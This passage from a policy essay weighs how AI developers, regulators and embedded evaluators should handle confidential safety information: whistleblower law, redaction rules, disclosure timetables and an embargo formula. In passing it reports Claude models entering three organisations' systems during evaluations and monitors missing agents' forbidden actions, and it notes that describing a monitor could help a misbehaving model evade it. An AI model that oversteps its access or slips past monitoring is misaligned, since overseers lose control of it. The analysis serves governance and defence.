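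Independent investigation would do the most to reduce a company's control over the record of its own incidents, as long as the investigators could read the logs and interview staff. Investigating every incident would be too expensive, so GovAI is right to reserve it for serious ones.

Safe harbours are harder to judge. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from liability that results from taking part in a reporting scheme. A narrow version would keep the report itself out of evidence but still let victims sue over the event. A broad version might excuse a company from paying for harm it had reported, leaving the victim to bear the loss. Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include opposing measures, both expanding legal privileges and limiting confidentiality protections. GovAI proposes only a pilot, which is reasonable because nobody has shown that such protection would change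 what a handful of very large companies report.

### Employees as a check

If a company files nothing or files a misleading account, its employees may be the only people who know, and speaking up can be expensive for them. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

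SB 53 protects fewer whistleblowers than its early drafts would have. Those drafts covered employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protection to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the San Francisco Public Press. That leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous behaviour.

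The amendments also narrowed what people can safely report. A warning that doesn't concern a breach of the law is protected only if it concerns a catastrophic risk, meaning one that meets the threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball", which is a slight overstatement because the employee needs reasonable grounds and doesn't have to be proved right. But LawAI fears that the threshold will discourage people, since few engineers could estimate how many deaths a new kind of failure might cause. By contrast, New York's general whistleblower law can protect a warning about significant harm to one person.

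Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said that if the protection covered too many people, more of them might use it unfairly, and that AI companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to control where a whistleblower can take them, but a weaker reason to leave out contractors, who could report to the same confidential authorities as employees.

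The law is stronger when a company breaks the reporting rules themselves. It protects *any* employee who tells the authorities that the company failed to report a critical safety incident or made a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief the company's directors or officers every quarter. But the fine for retaliation is only $10,000, so the possibility that the employee will sue is probably the greater deterrent.

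Federal proposals would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act and a similar amendment to a defence bill would protect warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the danger were legal and not catastrophic. Sayidali and colleagues note that the amendment also covers contractors.

Even a broad law would do little if the whistleblower could tell only the agency that had ignored the original report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, which commented on an earlier draft of the bill, asked for protection for people who go public when an authority handles a case badly, the danger is urgent or someone may destroy the evidence. The EU's Whistleblower Directive already has a similar rule for breaches of the laws it covers. It can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to take appropriate action, usually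 within three months, or when there is an imminent danger to the public. California could adopt this rule without letting employees publish whatever confidential information they choose.

### What partial publication can repair

A regulator can keep a report private and still publish totals, general lessons or the fact that it received the report. Each of these makes up for a different part of what is lost when only the regulator knows.

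| What secrecy weakens | What partial publication can restore | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on the regulator | Totals of reports received, investigated and resolved show whether it is acting | The power to make a company change |
| The accuracy of the record | Very little | Evidence the company never collected or left out |
| Learning by others | Most of it, if the lessons are prompt and specific | Details that would also help attackers |
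| Outside checking | The fact of a report shows people what to ask about | The evidence needed to test the company's account |
| Protection against leaks | Nothing | Control of files that someone has stolen |

The total number of incident reports is easy to misread. If California announced that it had received none in a year, that could mean that companies had no qualifying incidents, or that they had missed or hidden them. A rise could mean that models had become more dangerous or that companies had become more honest. Totals would be more useful alongside the results of audits and investigations, which can reveal incidents that companies should have reported.

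Sharing the lessons from an incident does the most to make up for this loss, because another developer usually needs to know how a safeguard failed, but not whose it was. But an annual report is a slow way to share those lessons. The United crew's near miss came only six weeks before the TWA crash, and an AI developer may train and release a new model within a few months.

Publishing which companies have filed reports restores some accountability but may make companies less candid. The example of aviation suggests treating compulsory and voluntary reports differently. A company that is legally required to report a serious incident can't lawfully stay silent to avoid being named. Where reporting a near miss is voluntary, the regulator will probably hear about more of them if it publishes the lessons without naming the company.

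## What should stay confidential, for how long, and what should end the secrecy?

Publishing part of a report works only if someone has decided which part to publish and when the rest can be released. In 2026, researchers and one chief executive proposed schemes for this. The schemes mostly divide information by level of detail, so that the public gets an outline and a few trusted bodies get the rest. They give less guidance on when to publish the rest.

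### Outlines for the public, details for a few

At the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 22 experts discussed *risk models*. These set out how an AI system could lead to harm and estimate the likelihood of each step. A model of an AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, might cover the steps from choosing a target to stealing its data. Participants supported sharing general insights widely, but sharing detailed scenarios and figures only with trusted technical bodies. How much each body saw would depend on its security clearance and legal powers.

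Some participants thought a risk model's structure was often more useful to others than its numbers, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since a hospital can act on knowing that AI makes fraudulent emails more convincing without knowing the estimated success rate. The claim is less plausible for biological weapons, where an ordered list of steps is already part of a recipe. The workshop paper lists some structural details among the things to hold back, and it leaves the design of these tiers to further research.

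Charnock and colleagues give more specific advice about information on how developers use models internally. They list 15 questions, in four groups, that developers should answer, and suggest which information should go only to regulators and trusted evaluators.

| Group | Examples of what to disclose | What to keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, for example in cyberattack skills | Exact use of computing power; for a short time, which public models they are related to |
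| Use | The tasks models perform, and how long they run without human steering | Where in the training process they work |
| Safeguards | What monitoring exists, and how the company has tested it | How particular monitors and filters work |
| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, and roughly how many employees have access | Which employees have access; details of audits |

A developer that found all 15 too burdensome could start with four: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how the abilities of its internal and public models differ, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. Charnock and colleagues chose these because they expect outsiders to learn a lot from the answers at little risk to the company.

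They also distinguish training methods that shape a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch specific violations. A developer can usually describe its training methods in public without exposing a weakness, but describing a particular monitor could show a person or a misbehaving model how to get around it.

The main limitation is that developers would decide what to publish until the risks of disclosure are clearer. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, since GlaxoSmithKline and DuPont both withheld evidence from regulators despite the legal risk.

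### What evaluators may publish

Evaluators who work inside a company can check what it writes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes giving them access similar to that of the company's own risk staff and considers how much of what they find should become public.

If nobody publishes anything about a review, a developer may be more willing to host it, but outsiders can't press the company to fix what the evaluators found. A bare statement that a review took place may mislead people into thinking the company passed. A summary gives the main findings and recommendations, but readers can't judge the evidence, and it may leave out near misses because they did no damage. A detailed report lets readers check the reasoning, but it takes longer to prepare and is more likely to expose a weakness or a trade secret.

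The paper recommends detailed reports at least every three months. The developer would check each report for factual errors and sensitive material, but the evaluators would have the final say over the text and would state whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its own response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for rejecting the others.

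In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to hosting such evaluators. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes the redaction rule he proposed for their reports. A developer could redact material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

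One weakness of this otherwise good rule is that an unfavourable finding is often commercially sensitive precisely because it is unfavourable. If evaluators found that a company's monitoring missed a third of its agents' forbidden actions, customers might leave, so the company could sincerely call the figure commercially sensitive. One way to apply the rule is to ask whether the company would have published a favourable figure. A company that advertises a 99% detection rate can hardly claim that a 67% rate is a trade secret. It could still redact an explanation of how to avoid detection, whatever the rate.

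Existing agreements have given developers more control than Amodei's rule would. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR could publish a separate report on four companies without their approval, but it did not mark every place where it had left out supporting context.

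Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish everything itself because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. How much METR can say will depend on the contract, especially on who decides what is commercially sensitive.

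The paper also discusses an *exit clause*, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learned the review's purpose and dates. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would be most useful to a company with something to hide. The paper recommends guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

Anthropic already publishes long risk assessments. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released in redacted form in August, lists the scope of redactions among recent changes to the company's safety policy. But Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Embedded evaluators would reduce that control if the company could not choose which of their findings to release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,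 proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law, and such a law could also set the same redaction rule for every company.

### Four tests

How sensitive a piece of information is depends on more than its level of detail. Four questions help to decide who should receive it and when secrecy should end:

1. Could a reader use it to do harm?
2. Can the problem be fixed?
3. Will others soon find it?
4. Who needs it to protect themselves?

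The answer to the first question determines which passages to withhold. The second determines whether secrecy can end when the problem is fixed. If nobody can fix it, the secrecy needs a review date instead. The third limits how long secrecy can work. The fourth determines who should be told first and whether a private warning can reach them all.

The exact prompt for a jailbreak may be dangerous to publish, even though thousands of businesses need to know that their AI product is vulnerable. The developer can usually resolve this by publishing a warning that leaves out the prompt.

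**Capability findings.** Knowing that a model writes exploits well gives an attacker little help, but the prompts and tools that produced the result might help a good deal. Because nobody can fix the ability itself and rivals will probably reach it, secrecy can only give defenders a head start, as O'Brien and colleagues propose. A few weeks seems reasonable. After that, owners of old or unusual systems need a public warning.

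For biological weapons, fewer people can act on the details. DNA manufacturers and health agencies can, so they should get more information than the public. Voters and legislators still need to know that the danger exists and roughly how serious it is, which they can learn without the scientific details.

After an incident or near miss, the victim needs the facts first, followed by other developers, so they can check their own models. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July was preliminary, but it was enough to prompt Anthropic to search its own test records. Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and it urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

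A near miss has no victim to warn, so the company can report it to the regulator first. Other developers can learn from it soon afterwards without being told the company's name.

**Flaws in safeguards.** A working jailbreak is the easiest of the six kinds to misuse, since anyone can copy and paste it. Other developers should get the full prompt in private, because they can't test their own models from a vague description. Any weapon instructions the prompt produced should stay secret even after the flaw is fixed.

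The ordinary rules of coordinated disclosure, under which a program's maintainers are told first, work well for most flaws in other people's systems, but not for a weakness in a common encryption method. A 90-day deadline would make the attack public long before most people could switch to another method. The name of the affected algorithm might be released much earlier than the attack, once defenders would gain more from knowing it than attackers would.

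**Security and internal-use arrangements.** A precise account of how a company guards its model could help someone steal it until the company changes those arrangements. Rivals won't discover them independently, so time alone doesn't weaken the case for secrecy. The public can make do with a summary, provided someone independent has checked it against the details.

**Risk assessments** contain pieces of all the other kinds of information, and it would be a mistake to keep a whole assessment as secret as its most dangerous page needs to be. The overall judgement should be public because it wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. A developer could decide when to release each sensitive passage based on its content, so that a jailbreak described in the assessment would be disclosed on the same schedule as one reported elsewhere.

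The table combines these answers. A dagger (†) marks an entry inferred from the four tests. The other entries follow an existing practice or a published proposal, but no single proposal covers the whole table.

| Information | First recipient | Public at once | Clock | What can end secrecy sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability finding | Government testers, and defenders who can prepare | Nothing for the first few weeks† | General description within 90 days; yearly review of dangerous methods† | Release of the model; a rival reaching the same ability†; theft or a leak† |
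| Incident | Owner of the affected system†, and the regulator | Preliminary notice, once it no longer exposes the victim† | Full account within 60 days of resolving the incident† | The victim's own announcement†; the same failure elsewhere† |
| Near miss | Regulator | Nothing† | Lessons without names every three months† | A real incident with the same cause† |
| Flaw in a safeguard | The developer, then government testers and other affected developers | Model, date of report and severity† | General description after a fix or 30 days†; yearly review of dangerous prompts and answers† | A leak†; evidence of misuse† |
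| Flaw in someone else's system | Maintainer | A hash or a dated entry | 30 to 90 days, depending on the finder; 7 if under attack | A fix, an attack, a leak or independent discovery |
| Security and internal use | Regulator and embedded evaluators | Summary | New summary every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | For the details, replacement of the arrangements† |
| Risk assessment | Embedded evaluators and the regulator | Conclusions, with marked redactions | Detailed report at least every three months | For each redacted passage, whatever applies to its contents† |

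The 90 days for a capability finding come from Charnock and colleagues' proposal that developers report on internal models at least that often. They would require an earlier report after a sudden jump in ability. Earlier reporting could shorten defenders' head start, so a developer could tell the regulator immediately and the public a few weeks later.

The 60-day period for an incident comes from the EU Code, which sets it for a company's final report to regulators. Here it also applies to a public account. The 30-day period for a jailbreak is a guess. Anthropic needed 19 days to bring Fable 5 back with an extra filter, but it was under unusual pressure. For downloadable models, the 30 days would mainly give other people time to prepare, since the developer can't fix existing copies.

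"Yearly review" means that someone outside the company checks each year whether publication would still be dangerous. A weapon recipe may always be too dangerous to publish, but the review is still useful because other details in the same file may have become harmless, for example if they concern a model nobody uses any more.

### How long should an embargo last?

A simple calculation shows how these considerations affect the length of an embargo. Suppose someone has privately reported a flaw, and the fix will be ready on day *T*. Attackers don't know about the flaw yet, but they may find it. The calculation needs three numbers:

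- *r* is the rate at which attackers find the flaw. If *r* is 0.01 per day, they take 100 days on average.
- *a* is the damage per day from secret attacks, once attackers have found the flaw and while defenders still know nothing.
- *b* is the damage per day after publication and before the fix. More attackers know about the flaw, but defenders can take precautions.

If attackers are equally likely to find the flaw on any day, the chance that they have found it by day *t* is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The expected damage from keeping the secret on that day is therefore *a*(1 − e^(−*rt*)). It starts at zero and rises towards *a*. The damage after publication is simply *b* per day. If the finder publishes on day *t*, the total expected damage is:

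*L*(*t*) = *a*[*t* − (1 − e^(−*rt*))/*r*] + *b*(*T* − *t*)

The first part is the damage during secrecy, added up from day 0 to day *t*. The second is the damage between publication and the fix. Waiting one more day makes sense as long as secrecy costs less that day than publication would. The best day to publish is when the two are equal:

*a*(1 − e^(−*rt*)) = *b*

Rearranging gives e^(−*rt*) = (*a* − *b*)/*a*, and so:

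*t* = (1/*r*) ln(*a*/(*a* − *b*))

If the fix arrives before that day, the finder should publish with the fix. If *b* is at least as large as *a*, the harm from secrecy never reaches the harm from publication, and the finder should wait for the fix however long it takes.

Suppose publication halves the daily damage, so that *b* is half of *a*. The formula then gives a best embargo of 69 days when *r* is 0.01 and 7 days when *r* is 0.1. So if attackers find flaws ten times faster, the best embargo is about a tenth as long.

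Nobody has measured *a*, *b* or *r* for AI flaws, so these numbers are illustrative. But they can show how much damage a wrong choice does. In the next table, *a* is 100 units of damage per day, *b* is 50, and the fix comes on day 90.

| Attackers' rate | Publish immediately | Publish on the best day | Wait for the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.01 | 4,500 | 2,966 (day 69) | 3,066 |
| *r* = 0.1 | 4,500 | 4,347 (day 7) | 8,000 |

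Knowing whether attackers are likely to find the flaw well before the fix matters much more than choosing the exact day to publish. If attackers are slow, waiting for the fix causes only about 3% more harm than publishing on the best day, while publishing immediately causes about 50% more. Waiting causes 84% more harm than the best choice if attackers are fast, and immediate publication is then only slightly worse than the best.

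The old habit of waiting for a fix made sense if attackers were slow to find flaws. Ablon and Bogart's estimate that outsiders find 5.7% of secret flaws in a year corresponds to an *r* of about 0.00016. With *b* at half of *a*, the formula would allow nearly 12 years of secrecy, longer than almost any fix would take. A second team reported the PHP flaw on the same day as the first, which suggests the rate is much higher now. But both teams were defenders, and one case can't establish how fast attackers work.

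PHP also shows why *b* matters as much as *r*. The developers were probably right to wait, even though the high rate of discovery would seem to call for publication within days. Publication would have exposed so many websites that *b* may well have been as large as *a*. A finder can use the embargo to reduce *b*, for example by helping the companies that filter web traffic prepare their defences, and may then be able to publish safely before the fix is ready.

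### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes that publication doesn't change the date of the fix. But Arora and colleagues found that publication tends to speed up fixes, so a vendor that expects secrecy to last until it has a fix may take longer to write one. Following the calculation therefore tends to lead to too much secrecy, especially when the result is to wait for the fix.

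It also assumes that attackers' rate of discovery stays the same. The release of a more capable model, or a rumour that names the affected product, could suddenly raise the rate. Finders should recalculate after either event. A second independent report is also a good reason to assume that *r* is higher than they thought.

Damage also continues after a fix is released, because many people install it late or never. The calculation counts only damage from attacks, and leaves out the value of holding a company to account and the lessons other developers could learn, both of which favour earlier publication.

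The formula also applies to AI dangers that have no fix date. If publication helps defenders enough to make *b* smaller than *a*, the information should come out on the same day as before. If it doesn't, the formula implies permanent secrecy. That seems right for a weapon recipe, because the public can do almost nothing with it, but it would be wrong for the general news that AI can help people make weapons, because DNA manufacturers can act on that news. A developer should therefore make the calculation separately for each level of detail.

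The worst problem is that developers can choose the formula's inputs. A developer that wants to avoid embarrassment can justify as long a delay as it likes by assuming that attackers are slow and that publication would be disastrous. The formula is therefore more useful for setting a general deadline in advance than for deciding each case.

### Fixed dates or case-by-case judgement?

A fixed date is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether it has passed, and a developer can't move it by arguing. But the same 90-day deadline may be too long for a flaw that several teams have already found and much too short for a weakness in encryption.

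Case-by-case judgement can account for those differences, but outsiders can hardly tell a careful decision from a convenient one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies that 12 developers wrote for themselves against 65 criteria. The best scored 34%, and the median was 18%. Most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and often left it unclear who made the final decision. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

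The low scores partly reflect how new the field is, since the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company can also be honest in using vague wording when nobody knows what a future model will do. But a policy of publishing "when appropriate" would have the same fault as these commitments, because nobody could show that the company had broken it.

Participants in the risk-modelling workshop leaned the other way on the related question of how often to update a risk model. They generally agreed that calendar dates alone were not enough and that an update should follow important events, such as the release of a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or evidence that a central assumption was wrong. With a fixed schedule, people can end up relying on old estimates when things change fast and wasting time on updates when little has changed.

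Charnock and colleagues argue that a fixed schedule is easier to enforce, while reports prompted by events are more informative but rely on companies to notice and admit that something has changed. They therefore want a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. A report can be short if little has changed since the last one.

The same approach would suit confidentiality. Each secret would have a deadline for publication or, for the most dangerous details, for an outside review. Events named in advance could bring the deadline forward, and only an extension could push it back. This keeps most of the certainty of a fixed date while allowing a quick response to a leak or an attack.

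Many of the events that should end secrecy, such as an unexpected jump in ability or the failure of a safeguard, are visible only inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* makes the same point about events that should prompt a new review, since evaluators depend on the developer to tell them. Evaluators with continuous access could see many such events directly. Their contract would also need to let them report a missed deadline to someone who could enforce it. The paper suggests going first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board, and in exceptional cases to a government body.

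### Who should grant extensions?

Existing systems give the power to extend secrecy to different parties. The SEC can extend a confidential treatment order, the Attorney General can delay a company's report of a cyberattack, and Google Project Zero decides whether a vendor gets more time. In each case, the party that wants secrecy has to ask someone else. Some AI arrangements let the developer decide alone. A developer might forbid a researcher ever to publish a jailbreak, or use an exit clause to block an evaluator's findings, which in effect gives it an indefinite extension.

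The finder of a flaw is usually well placed to grant a short extension, because it knows the technical details and can judge whether a promised fix is real. Project Zero's 14-day extension for vendors that have nearly finished a fix is a sensible model, since it rewards a definite plan and is too short to be worth abusing. But a finder may not know how many businesses depend on an AI model, and it may want the credit for publishing.

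An independent body should decide on longer extensions. The Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel propose could do this for flaws in AI models. For capability findings and serious incidents, a government body would be better because it could consult defenders and see classified evidence. It should not be an agency that might want to exploit the weakness. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the most natural candidate, though it would need legal authority that it seems to lack.

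An intelligence agency might still have a good reason to ask for delay, such as an operation that publication would ruin, and it could put its case to the same body. A limit on the total delay would help, like the 120 days that apply to the Attorney General. Any further extension would then require a new decision from someone else.

A few rules would keep extensions rare. Publication should go ahead on the original date unless the body has granted an extension by then, so that a slow answer doesn't become an extension by default. The applicant should have to explain what harm publication would do and how it would use the extra time. A second extension should require new evidence. When the body grants an extension, it should publish that fact, the length, and the general reason, unless even that would reveal the secret.

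This would be far too much work for every software flaw that AI finds, and finders and maintainers can settle most of those between themselves. An independent body could focus on the far fewer cases in which a developer wants to keep a dangerous ability, a serious incident or a widely shared jailbreak secret beyond the usual date.
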